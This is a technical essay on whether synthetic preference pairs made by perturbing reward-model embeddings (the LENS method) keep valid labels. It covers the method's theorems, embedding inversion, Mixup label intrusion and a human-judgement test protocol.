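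The theorem also requires ε to be the largest reconstruction error for any embedding, but 0.83 is an average of squared errors on held-out data. By the paper's formula, the typical distance between an embedding and its reconstruction is √0.83, or 0.91. If the software also averaged over the 4,096 entries of each embedding, as common mean squared error functions do by default, the typical distance would be about 58. In either case, the largest error is presumably higher.

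Two details of the setup have smaller effects. The probability of 1 − δ applies to one pair at a time, so t would have to rise from 0.64 to about 0.85 to cover all 7,000 synthetic pairs in the 8× experiment at once. But LENS keeps only the most likely of several noisy codes, which should make the actual moves shorter than the theorem allows.

### The judge is another reward head

Tao and colleagues also checked the ordering directly. They trained a head on 100,000 pairs, used it as a stand-in for r\*, and scored original pairs and their synthetic versions. The average gap fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, far less than the bound permits when its constants are set to 1, and 93.9% of pairs kept their order. This is much stronger evidence than the theorem provides that LENS preserves a reward head's ranking. But about one pair in 16 changed order, and at that rate about 430 of the 7,000 synthetic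 pairs at 8× would too.

Neither the theorem nor the check involves people. Suppose the weekly methotrexate reply is the preferred response in a pair, and LENS moves its embedding to the daily reply's embedding. If the head gives the weekly and daily replies nearly the same reward, the reward gap within the pair hardly changes. The theorem holds, and the check counts the pair among the 93.9%. But informed people might now prefer the other response. A test that uses the head as judge cannot detect an invariance error that the head shares with the synthetic data.

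The 93.9% figure measures how often the head ranked a pair the same way before and after the perturbation, not how often its original ranking matched the human label. If the head agreed with the labels on 75% of the original pairs, its agreement with the copied labels could be anywhere from about 69% to 81%. The original pairs also came from the training set, so the head had probably trained on many of them, and its gaps may be larger on those pairs than on new ones.

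The assumptions on r\* are easy to satisfy because they concern only steepness. According to the paper, networks with standard activation functions and bounded weights meet them. A head that gives every response the same reward also meets them; its L_r is zero and the gap cannot shrink. Reversing the sign of every reward would leave L_r unchanged, and the inequality would still hold, even though the head would then rank every pair in the opposite order.

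r\* is the head with the lowest average loss on real responses. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough network, its rewards for common responses should come close to people's pooled utilities, and it is reasonable to expect the same for realised embeddings that resemble the training data. But almost all of LENS's outputs lie at unrealised embeddings, where the average loss does not constrain r\*, so its values there are extrapolations.

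The bound also gets weaker as the reward model gets better at telling such replies apart. Suppose the weekly and daily replies were 0.62 apart, like the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, and r\* correctly gave them rewards 3 apart. Then L_r would have to be at least 3/0.62, or 4.8, if α = 1. Even with the smaller noise and L_g = 1, the possible loss would be about 8.7, three times the average gap. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for a head that reacts to the dosage, because its L_r must be large, while a head that ignores the dosage can have a small L_r and a reassuring bound.

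### A reversed inequality in Theorem 2

Theorem 2 is about the reward model that results from training on the synthetic pairs. Its estimation error is the amount by which its average Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of r\*. For a head trained on N original pairs, standard learning theory gives an upper bound of

C√(D/N),

where C is a constant and D is the embedding's dimension plus a small term for the confidence level. If synthetic pairs make the dataset k times as large, the bound becomes

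C√(D/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k)·B·N^(−p).

The first term is smaller than before because there are more pairs. The second is a penalty because synthetic embeddings don't follow the same distribution as real ones. The paper assumes that this penalty shrinks at the same rate, N^(−p), as the VAE's reconstruction error. Dividing the new bound by the old one gives

1/√k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρ·N^(1/2 − p), where ρ = B/(C√D).

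As k grows, this ratio approaches ρ·N^(1/2 − p). Some amount of augmentation lowers the bound exactly when that limit is below 1, so the condition is

N^(1/2 − p) < 1/ρ.

Tao and colleagues estimate C at 0.24, B at 5.63 and p at 0.26, with D about 4,099. Then 1/ρ is 2.73, and the condition is N^0.24 < 2.73. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.24 keeps the direction of the inequality and gives N < 65.6. They instead conclude that N must be *greater* than 65.6, and therefore that the requirement is easy to meet in practice.

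With these constants and 1,000 original pairs, 8× augmentation roughly doubles the bound. It lowers the bound only if there are 18 original pairs or fewer. Ordinary sampling error shrinks like N^(−0.5), but the penalty shrinks only like N^(−0.26), so the penalty matters relatively more when a developer has more real pairs. The paper's conclusion would have the right direction if p were above 0.5.

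This does not prove that LENS harms reward models trained on more than 65 pairs, because both expressions are only upper bounds on the errors. An error of at most 1.0 can still be smaller than an error of at most 0.5. LENS did raise the gold reward with far more than 65 original pairs, and the theorem is consistent with that gain but does not explain it.

The fitted constants are harder to dismiss, because Tao and colleagues obtained C and B from the measured errors of trained heads. At 1,000 pairs, the fitted curves give an estimation error of 0.49 without synthetic pairs and 0.81 when synthetic pairs double the dataset. A head that gives every response the same reward, and so predicts 50% for every choice, has a total loss of log 2, or 0.69. The augmented head would therefore predict people's choices worse than that. Either the curves fit poorly at this size or augmentation made the head's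 probabilities much too confident. The second possibility is compatible with the higher gold rewards, because best-of-16 selection uses only the ranking, and an overconfident head can still rank drafts well.

The penalty term should also level off instead of falling towards zero as the VAE gets more data. By Theorem 1, a synthetic embedding can be as far as L_g·t + ε from its original, and more data shrinks only ε, not the noise. The argument for the penalty compares the average rewards of real and synthetic embeddings without using the preference labels, so it would give the same bound if every synthetic label were reversed.

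The abstract in the proceedings of NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper in 2025, still includes the guarantee of better generalisation.

### What would be enough

The proof of Theorem 1 becomes a proof about people if we replace the reward head with people's utility. Let u(e) be the pooled utility, on the Bradley–Terry scale, of the response with embedding e. A copied label is certain to hold under three conditions:

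1. Between any two embeddings in the region, people's utility changes by at most H times the distance.
2. Neither embedding in the pair moves by more than R.
3. The original gap in utility, u(e⁺) − u(e⁻), is greater than 2HR.

Each utility then changes by at most HR, so the gap shrinks by at most 2HR and stays positive. If a synthetic embedding is unrealised, someone must first assign it a text, and R must be at least the distance from the original embedding to that text's embedding.

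In the two-coordinate example, people's utility is the first coordinate plus three times the second, so H is √10, or about 3.2. The gap between A and B is 0.5, so the label is guaranteed to stay correct if both responses move by less than about 0.08. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since longer moves can also preserve the label, for instance when they follow a nuisance direction or change both utilities equally.

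The required margin can exclude most pairs. The illustration above used possible losses of 1.8 and 2.9. Applied to people's utility, a gap of 1.8 means that 86% of people choose the preferred response, and a gap of 2.9 means that 95% do. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the utilities of one language model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. If the distribution's standard deviation is 1, only about 20% of random pairs differ by more than 1.8, and about 4% by more than 2.9.

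Pairs with small margins also have the least reliable labels, even before anyone perturbs them. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two utilities are close, and in their example annotators pick the truly better response only 67.5% of the time. But their analysis also supports comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because the size of a gap is hard to estimate when one response nearly always wins. So the most useful comparisons for estimating a gap often have the labels that are least safe to copy to perturbed pairs.

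### Do people's preferences change smoothly?

Theorists often assume something like the first condition. Sun and colleagues assume that people's utility is a smooth function of a known embedding, and they prove that a trained head then approaches it, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, also assume a smooth true reward and add a condition on margins. For the best response to a prompt and any rival, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability ½ + t or less must be at most

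c·t^(a/(1 − a)),

where a is between 0 and 1 and a larger a means clearer preferences. With a = ½ and c = 2, for example, the best response wins against a given rival with probability 55% or less on at most 10% of prompts.

Errors in the learned reward do less harm when preferences are clear. Up to a constant, the bound on the utility lost by trusting the learned reward is its mean squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2a). If that error is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 without the margin condition and approaches 0.001 as a approaches 1. But the condition covers only comparisons that include the best response. A preference pair may consist of two mediocre responses that people find almost equally good, and copying its label would still be risky.

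The main argument for smoothness is that if people's utility jumped unpredictably between neighbouring embeddings, a developer could learn nothing about a new response from a few thousand comparisons. Reward models do generalise to new responses, and the explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained generalised to paraphrases especially well. People's utility must therefore vary fairly smoothly over much of the embedding space.

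But this success can't come from smoothness alone. Luo and colleagues' bound contains a term that shrinks like N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where β measures smoothness and d is the dimension of the input. If the input is a 4,096-dimensional embedding and β = 1, halving that term takes 2^4098 times as many comparisons. Real reward models are trained on thousands of comparisons, so preferences must have more structure than smoothness. For example, they might depend mostly on a few directions, with utility steep in those and almost flat in the rest. Good average accuracy is weak evidence of how steep utility is in those few directions, and H has to cover them.

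A finite H exists for texts of limited length as long as no two of them share an embedding, but a single pair like the weekly and daily replies is enough to make H large.

Negation is the best-studied example of a short edit that reverses meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a simple test with three sentences, in which the first should be much more similar to the second than to the third, and most general-purpose embedding models failed it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* reports a cosine similarity of 0.98 after negation, which puts two vectors of equal length only 20% of that length apart. Deng and colleagues found a similar problem with pairs of answers that differ only in a number.

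Other evidence suggests that embeddings do register negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text embeddings of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The shifts for different concepts had fairly consistent directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Using this shared direction to rank images placed an image without the concept above one with it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Phrases with "not a" matched the negation signal better than phrases with "no".

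In the natural examples of *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, sentences that reversed the original's meaning shared about 72% of their words with it, while faithful restatements shared only about 6%. The paper suggests that this imbalance led to the belief that embeddings can't represent negation.

These findings are better evidence that a reward head can detect negation than that a copied label is valid. If negation moves embeddings in a consistent direction, a head can learn to react to it. But the first condition limits how much people's utility may change over a given distance, so a reversal over a short distance requires a large H whether or not a head could detect it. None of these results come from reward models, whose embeddings may differ.

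A guarantee could be useful without covering every pair. For moderate values of H and R, let m be the share of pairs whose original gap is 2HR or less, s the share in which people's utility changes faster than H allows, and δ the share in which an embedding moves further than R. Any pair outside these three groups keeps its label, so label validity is at least 1 − m − s − δ. If m were 10%, s were 3% and δ were 5%, at least 82% of the copied labels would be right. A developer can calculate δ from the embeddings, but estimating m and s requires people's judgements of actual texts, because both depend on what people prefer.

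## What do perturbed embeddings say when turned back into text?

People can judge a synthetic embedding only after it is turned into text. The technique for doing this, embedding inversion, comes mostly from privacy research. Companies often store documents as embeddings, and an attacker who steals the embeddings may be able to recover the documents. The same technique could show what a perturbed embedding means in words, if it is accurate enough.

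### Recovering text from a vector

Vec2Text, a widely used method, uses two language models. The inverter takes the target embedding and generates a first guess at the text. The corrector then takes the guess, its embedding, the target and the difference between the two vectors, and generates a better guess. The corrector repeats this step until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target. Both models learn from ordinary texts and their embeddings, without labels.

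Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on about 8.8 million web passages for each of three text-embedding models. They tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows how often it recovered the exact text, ignoring capitalisation.

| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
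| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

In its original tests, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts at best. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and a quick search with at most five corrections, so the gap doesn't show that newer embeddings are harder to invert.

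The high rate for health questions may come from common openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without much help from the embedding. Running the inverter with another text's embedding would show how much it relies on such guesses, but Elaasar and Lopes did not include this control. They also did not measure how often the inverter reproduced numbers correctly, although a wrong number can make a reply about methotrexate dangerous.

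Vec2Text works poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) inverted embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts, which average 304 tokens. They trained a small adapter that converts an embedding into an input for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and fine-tuned the language model to write the abstract. The reconstructed abstracts usually kept the topic but lost details. In one, 463 patients became 1,000. In another, "daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment.

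Newer methods are easier to apply to an unfamiliar model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which doesn't need stolen embeddings whose texts are known. A language model proposes sentences, and Zero2Text keeps those whose embeddings best match the target embedding.

### Two errors and a round-trip check

Inversion can add two errors. The recovered text's embedding can differ from the target, and the inverter can produce ordinary prose from an unusual vector. The second error is easy to overlook because the text reads well.

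Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of random pairs of abstracts and turned the averages back into text. Two medically trained members of the team then tried to pick the real abstract when shown one real and one generated. They chose the generated one in 22 of 50 trials of this test, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that their model maps new vectors to plausible clinical trials, but a language model trained on abstracts may write a plausible one whatever vector it receives. An automated judge gave abstracts recovered from unaltered embeddings 0.92 for fluency but only 0.34 for describing the same clinical trial as the original.

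However, when the researchers moved embeddings along a direction associated with the participants' sex or age, the abstracts recovered by the inverter changed accordingly. Large, deliberate moves can therefore show up in the text, but this doesn't guarantee that small random ones will.

A round-trip check measures the first error by embedding the recovered text t with the original model φ and computing its distance from the target embedding ê, |φ(t) − ê|. Ondov and colleagues report the cosine similarity between these two embeddings, which reached 0.87 for real abstracts and 0.83 for averaged embeddings. For unit vectors, a cosine similarity of c means a distance of √(2 − 2c), so these values correspond to distances of about 0.51 and 0.58.

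Whether 0.58 is acceptable depends on how far the target is from its sources. The average of two unit vectors with similarity c has a similarity of √((1 + c)/2) to each of them. If two abstracts have a similarity of 0.4, each has a similarity of 0.84 to their average, which makes both slightly closer to it than the typical recovered text is. For a perturbed embedding, the round-trip distance should likewise be much shorter than the perturbation. Otherwise, the original response may represent the perturbed embedding better than the recovered text does.

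It also helps to invert the unperturbed embedding. If "once a week" already comes back as "once a day", the inverter caused the change. For LENS, one could also pass the embedding through the VAE without noise and invert the result. The likely cause is compression if "day" first appears at this stage, and noise if it appears only after noise is added.

The round-trip check does not show which response people prefer. If the embeddings of the weekly and daily replies are close together, a vector between them may be close to both, and either text would pass. A good score also doesn't guarantee readable text. Ondov and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Vec2Text scored 0.82 but produced phrases such as "resected apnea", and its abstracts fooled the experts in only one of 50 pairs.

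Perturbed embeddings may also be especially hard to invert. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes adding noise to embeddings as a common defence against inversion, and LENS relies on added noise too.

### When the new example already has another label

Text recovered by a perfect inverter could still show that a synthetic example has the wrong label. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, identified this problem in Mixup, a method that blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion. An equal blend of a handwritten 1 and 5 can look like an 8, but its label is half "1" and half "5". They call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid examples.

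The argument assumes that every valid example has exactly one label. A blend of two examples with different labels gets a split label. If the blend is itself a valid example, the split label must be wrong, and no classifier can fit both that label and the true one. A blend outside the manifold of valid examples has no true label, so this conflict does not arise.

Intrusion can also happen when both sources have the same label. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, give an example with three points on a line, where the points at −1 and +1 belong to class 1 and the point at 0 belongs to class 2. Mixup can blend the outer points into a new point at 0 and label it class 1, which conflicts with the real point there. They calculate that this reduces the classifier's margin, a measure of how well it separates the classes, from the maximum of 1/2 to 7/16. Blending only points from different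 classes avoids this loss.

GenLabel replaces the blended label. It estimates how likely each class is to produce the new point, then divides the label among the classes in proportion to these likelihoods. For the point at 0, nearly all the weight goes to class 2. Because only the proportions matter, the method can also give confident labels to points that are very unlikely under every class. A point with a likelihood of 10⁻¹² under class 1 and 10⁻¹⁴ under class 2 gets a label that is 99% class 1.

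### Reading mixed embeddings

In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used inversion to look for intrusion in text. They blended sentence embeddings from a BERT classifier and passed the result through an adapter to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which generated a sentence from it. Their examples come from TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer they need.

An equal blend of "What is the Milky Way?" (description) and "What year was Mercury discovered?" (numeric) became "What is the name of this planet?", which asks for an entity. The researchers call this outside intrusion, because the new question belongs to neither original type. In inside intrusion, the new question belongs entirely to one of the two original types. A label split between the two types is wrong in both cases.

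Kong and colleagues inspected recovered sentences by hand and concluded that intrusion was widespread at every mixing ratio. All four of their published cases show it, two with equal weights and two with a 90% weight on one source. To measure how often it occurs, they asked ChatGPT-4o whether the blended label was appropriate for each of 100 generated TREC sentences. Their chart shows intrusion becoming less common as one source gets more weight. The paper's text describes this trend but gives no overall percentage.

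The count probably overstates how often the blended vectors intrude. Llama writes a proper question whenever it can, and a proper TREC question normally has one type, so a label split between two types will look wrong for almost any fluent output. Outside intrusion is better evidence of a problem, but the inverter could have caused that too. When Kong and colleagues checked reconstruction on unblended sentences, the recovered sentence was about as similar to the original as another sentence of the same class. Reconstruction that close is enough to preserve a broad category, but perhaps not a detail that decides a preference.

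To reduce intrusion, they had Llama assign a single new label to each recovered sentence, which worked better than keeping the blended labels. With one human-labelled example per class, the full method was 54.9% accurate on Yahoo questions, compared with 51.6% for ordinary Mixup and 47.7% without augmentation. On TREC, the figures were 41.6%, 37.7% and 36.8%. Across three datasets and three small training sizes, the improvement over Mixup was statistically significant in five of nine comparisons.

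Adding poorly inverted examples can be worse than adding no data. On AG News with one example per class, removing the stage that adapts the inverter to the classifier's embeddings lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 56.4%, below the 70.1% achieved without augmentation.

### Empty space between the classes

Measurements on images seem to contradict the finding that intrusion is common. In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023) blended embeddings of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. For each blend, they measured the squared distance to the nearest real embedding from a class not in the blend. This distance averaged between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five Mixup methods they tested. They suggest that real data fill only a tiny part of the embedding space, so most blends land in the empty space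 between classes.

This explanation is plausible, but the distances alone don't establish it. A value of 0.46 is hard to interpret without knowing the usual distance between real images of different classes. The researchers searched only within each training batch of 128 images, which has little more than one image per class on average, so the nearest image in the full dataset may be much closer. An average can also hide a minority of blends that do land on real data.

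Both findings can still be right, because Venkataramanan and colleagues measured where the blended vector is, while Kong and colleagues examined the text that an inverter produced from it. Even if a vector lies far from all real data, the inverter will turn it into an ordinary sentence with an ordinary label. The round-trip distance would help to show whether this has happened. If it is short, the blended vector is close to a text with another label, but if it is long, the vector may be far from any real text and the apparent intrusion may come from the inverter.

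### Intrusion in preference pairs

A response can win one comparison and lose the next, so "preferred" is not a class that a single response can belong to. Intrusion in preference data therefore has to involve a pair. It occurs when two real responses to the same prompt have nearly the same embeddings as a synthetic pair, but people's preference between them is the opposite of the copied label. Moving the weekly methotrexate reply's embedding onto the daily reply's could cause intrusion, and so could a perturbation that improves the rejected response.

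The three-point example has a counterpart here. One reply might say to take methotrexate once a week, and another might say to take a folic acid supplement once a day. People might prefer both to a vague but harmless reply. A blend of the first two replies' embeddings could be close to the embedding of a reply that says to take methotrexate once a day, which people would reject.

A reward model's embedding represents the prompt as well as the response, so the inverter might change the patient's question along with the answer. People might then compare answers to different questions. It would be better to give the inverter the original prompt, have it write only a response, and embed the two together for the round-trip check.

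A vector that no text produces has no preference label to preserve, but training still uses the label that the algorithm assigns. In the two-coordinate example, the head has weights (1, 0) and mistakenly ranks A, at (1.0, 0.2), above B, at (0.8, 0.4). Suppose training adds a synthetic pair whose preferred embedding minus its rejected one is (0.5, −0.5), and one training step adds a fifth of this difference to the weights. The weights become (1.1, −0.1), and the rewards become 1.08 for A and 0.84 for B. The mistaken gap in A's favor grows from 0.20 to 0.24, even if no text has an embedding near the synthetic pair.

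Such vectors can also help training. Guo and colleagues argue that Mixup works by restricting how a model behaves away from real data. Many models fit the training examples equally well, and these restrictions rule out some of them without contradicting any true label. Whether the remaining models are better depends on the restrictions. In the LENS experiments, LENS improved the reward head, while Gaussian sampling, one of the baselines, made it worse.

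LENS's decoder produces embeddings, and Tao and colleagues tested the synthetic pairs with a reward head instead of turning them back into text. The inversion experiments described here used general text encoders or a topic classifier, so they don't show what the synthetic embeddings of any reward-model method mean in words. A developer could train an inverter for LENS without new human labels, because training would require only responses and their embeddings. But in Elaasar and Lopes's tests, Vec2Text failed to recover most 80-character texts exactly, and chat responses are often much longer.

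## How can one test with people whether augmented labels still hold?

Once a perturbed embedding has a corresponding text, researchers can ask people which response they prefer and compare their answers with the copied label. Tao and colleagues did not run this test on LENS. Other researchers have run similar tests on reworded texts and synthetic preference pairs, and their results show what a good test needs.

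### What happens to labels when words change

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one case, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers took 100 successful attacks for each combination of method and dataset. Ten crowd workers compared each altered passage with the original and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

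Earlier studies had often asked people only how similar the two texts were. According to Morris and colleagues, that question favours the attack, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. The weekly and daily methotrexate replies are very similar by that standard.

Asking about meaning is better, but it can still miss a change of label. The same paper gives the example of a classifier that tells Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Preferences depend on tone and clarity as well as meaning, so a faithful paraphrase can lose a comparison that the original won. It is therefore safest to ask people which response they prefer, the same question that the original label answered.

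In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews of films and services as positive or negative, in order to test nine word-swapping attacks. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews in shuffled order, and never saw two versions of the same review. Participants contradicted the dataset's label on 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones. Since they also disagreed with the labels of unaltered reviews, the attacks can't be blamed for all the disagreement on altered ones.

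The rate for altered reviews ranged from 12.5% for the attack IGA to 44.6% for BAE and CLARE. The number of changed words did not predict whether the label still held, so counting edits would have been a poor way to choose a safe limit.

The closest parallel to perturbing a reward model's embedding is in *Elephant in the Room*, by Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020). Three of the attacks they tested shift the embeddings of individual words and then substitute the nearest real words. Two tended to produce word salad, and the third also produced incoherent sentences. An automatic fluency model rated some of the word salad as very acceptable. The paper argues that only people can decide whether a label still holds.

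### Synthetic preference labels

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tests labels that come from an instruction instead of a human comparison. Its program tells an AI customer-service agent to behave badly, acceptably or well on a criterion such as friendliness. The program generates two conversations at different levels and labels the higher-level one as better. Two language models then compare the conversations, and the program discards the pair if either model's choice differs from the label.

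Six people, in two panels of three, judged 150 pairs in random order without knowing the instructions. The majority agreed with 73.3% of the labels before filtering (95% interval 66% to 80%) and with 84.6% of the labels on the 104 pairs that passed both filters (76% to 90%). Because the filtered pairs are a subset of the original ones, comparing kept pairs with rejected ones is more informative than comparing these two overlapping intervals. The majority agreed with 96 of the 114 labels that the first filter kept, but with only 14 of the 36 that it rejected. The second filter did little to improve agreement, since 8 of the 10 labels it rejected matched the majority.

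Even the kept labels were wrong about 15% of the time by this measure. Some of those apparent errors may be the judges' mistakes, because two judges on a panel agreed only 67.6% of the time on average. Chang and colleagues recruited all six judges from their own company, and other users of customer service might have chosen differently.

*PairPref* (2026), which concerns when an assistant should apply a preference that a user stated earlier, directly compares revised and unchanged pairs of situations. Two annotators checked 200 pairs. They confirmed the direction of the label for all 93 unchanged pairs, but both reversed it for 16 of the 107 revised pairs (15%). Carelessness is unlikely to explain these reversals, since there were none among the unchanged pairs.

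### How stable are people's choices?

A judge may contradict a copied label because the edit mattered, or because the same judge would have chosen differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changed answers may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the opposite response.

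We can turn this into a rough error rate. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and each choice independently reflects it with probability a. Two choices by the same person then match with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.68 gives a = 0.8, so each choice would be wrong 20% of the time, and even a perfect predictor of people's preferences would match only 80% of single choices.

Some people may have no fixed preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which annotators for PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, scored identical content differently. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people without a real opinion. The sample contains only inconsistent cases, so we can't use it to estimate how common non-attitudes are. The paper notes that we can't estimate this from the more widely used preference datasets either,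 because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. The page no longer showed the other response, so this partly tests memory, but the result still means that a sensible written explanation is poor evidence for a label. The same people agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, one of the two datasets used to test LENS, only 56.1% of the time, so a study of copied labels needs to check the original labels too.

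Averages can be much steadier than single choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements in half and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them. A researcher can likewise measure how often augmented labels fail across many pairs, even if no single judgement is trustworthy.

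### Language models as substitute judges

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model instead. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash choose between responses in 155,577 pairs from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Excluding ties, it matched the users' choices 68.12% of the time.

Gemini may have been right about some of the other 32%. If Gemini and the Arena users each made independent errors 20% of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of choices. Still, Gemini's labels were worse for training. With all examples weighted equally, a reward model trained on 110,000 of them had a higher test loss than one trained on 45,000 human labels.

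How often a language model agrees with people depends heavily on the task and on whether it is compared with individual choices or a majority vote. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted participants' strong preferences only 59.6% of the time. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), another model matched the human majority 90.14% of the time. The second task was narrower, since it involved judging only which response was more personalised and useful for a given user profile, and a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual choices.

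Two models may agree because they share the same biases. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and language models compared research ideas, with ties allowed. Two language models gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, while a person and a model agreed 64% to 65% of the time and two people 44.0%. Direct contradictions occurred in 10% or less of comparisons for every pairing, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. Agreement between two models therefore overstated how often people would agree with a model.

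### A protocol

The following test would measure label validity within a chosen radius:

1. Specify the group of judges and the question, preferably the same ones that produced the original labels.
2. Turn perturbed embeddings into text and apply the round-trip check.
3. Sample altered pairs by perturbation size, reward margin and kind of change.
4. Mix them with unaltered pairs. Show the two responses in random order, hide which pairs are altered, and never show one judge both versions of a pair.
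5. Let judges answer "equal" or "cannot judge" as well as choosing a response.
6. Collect several judgements per pair, and repeat some pairs later in the opposite order.
7. Record whether the reward model's ranking changed, and report both error rates.
8. Decide in advance what flip rate is too high.

The flip rate is the share of altered pairs on which the group's preference reverses. If the original labels are right, it equals one minus the label validity.

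For step 3, researchers should compare the size of perturbations with that of harmless rewordings in the same embedding space. The changes tested might include wording, tone, numbers and negation, and a single average over all of them could hide a failure in one kind.

The "equal" option needs care because some people use it much more often than others. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and that those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Reversals and ties are best reported separately, because an edit that makes two responses equally good weakens the copied label without reversing it. "Cannot judge" serves the same purpose as the garbage label in image studies, and counting those answers as ties would make an unreadable response look like a good one.

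*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how similar people find pairs of responses. It included repeated pairs and pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive judges. Judges gave identical pairs the maximum similarity score in all 16 judgements in the first round and in 15 of 16 in the second. In a preference test, the correct answer for an identical pair is "equal".

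Step 7 separates bad labels from bad rewards. Suppose people and the reward model agree on 1,000 original pairs. After an alteration, people's preference reverses on 120 pairs and the model's ranking reverses on 60, including 40 where both reverse. The model makes 80 invariance errors and 20 sensitivity errors, but the copied label is wrong on all 120 pairs where people's preference reversed. For pairs made in embedding space, the researcher should record one reward for the perturbed vector and another for the recovered text, because training uses the vector and people judge the text.

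The acceptable flip rate depends on what the labels are for. Test-set accuracy is a poor guide to it, because randomly swapping 10% of training labels lowered the accuracy of one of Wu's reward models by only 0.9 points. A stricter limit makes sense for pairs with small margins, because swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

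### Correcting for judges' mistakes

Suppose judges contradict the old label on 25% of unaltered pairs and 31% of altered ones. The 6-point difference is smaller than the flip rate because judges also make mistakes on pairs whose preference has reversed, and these mistakes agree with the old label.

Assume that the original labels are right and that each judge errs 25% of the time, where an error is a departure from what most of the group prefers. Let f be the flip rate. Judges contradict the label on 75% of the flipped pairs and 25% of the others, so

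0.75f + 0.25(1 − f) = 0.31.

Solving this gives

f = (0.31 − 0.25) / (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 12%,

which is twice the raw difference.

Applying the same correction to Dyrmishi and colleagues' contradiction rates of 28.14% and 11.22% gives an estimated flip rate of 0.1692/0.7756, or about 22%.

To find out how many pairs the test needs, we can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 31% at the 5% significance level, each group needs

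(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 0.06² ≈ 870 pairs,

with one judgement per pair.

Taking the majority verdict of three judges lowers the error rate from 25% to about 16% if their mistakes are independent. About 360 pairs per group are then enough, but this requires about 1,080 judgements instead of 870. Estimating an average therefore takes fewer judgements if more pairs are judged once each. Several judgements per pair are needed to establish *which* pairs flipped, and therefore which of the two errors the reward model made on each.

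Measuring a difference precisely is also harder than detecting it. With 870 pairs per group, the 95% interval around the 12% estimate runs from about 4% to 20%. If the limit was 10%, this result doesn't show whether the radius is acceptable. A cautious rule would accept a radius only if the whole interval is below the limit. At a true flip rate of 5%, it takes about 2,400 pairs per group to narrow the interval to 5 points on either side.

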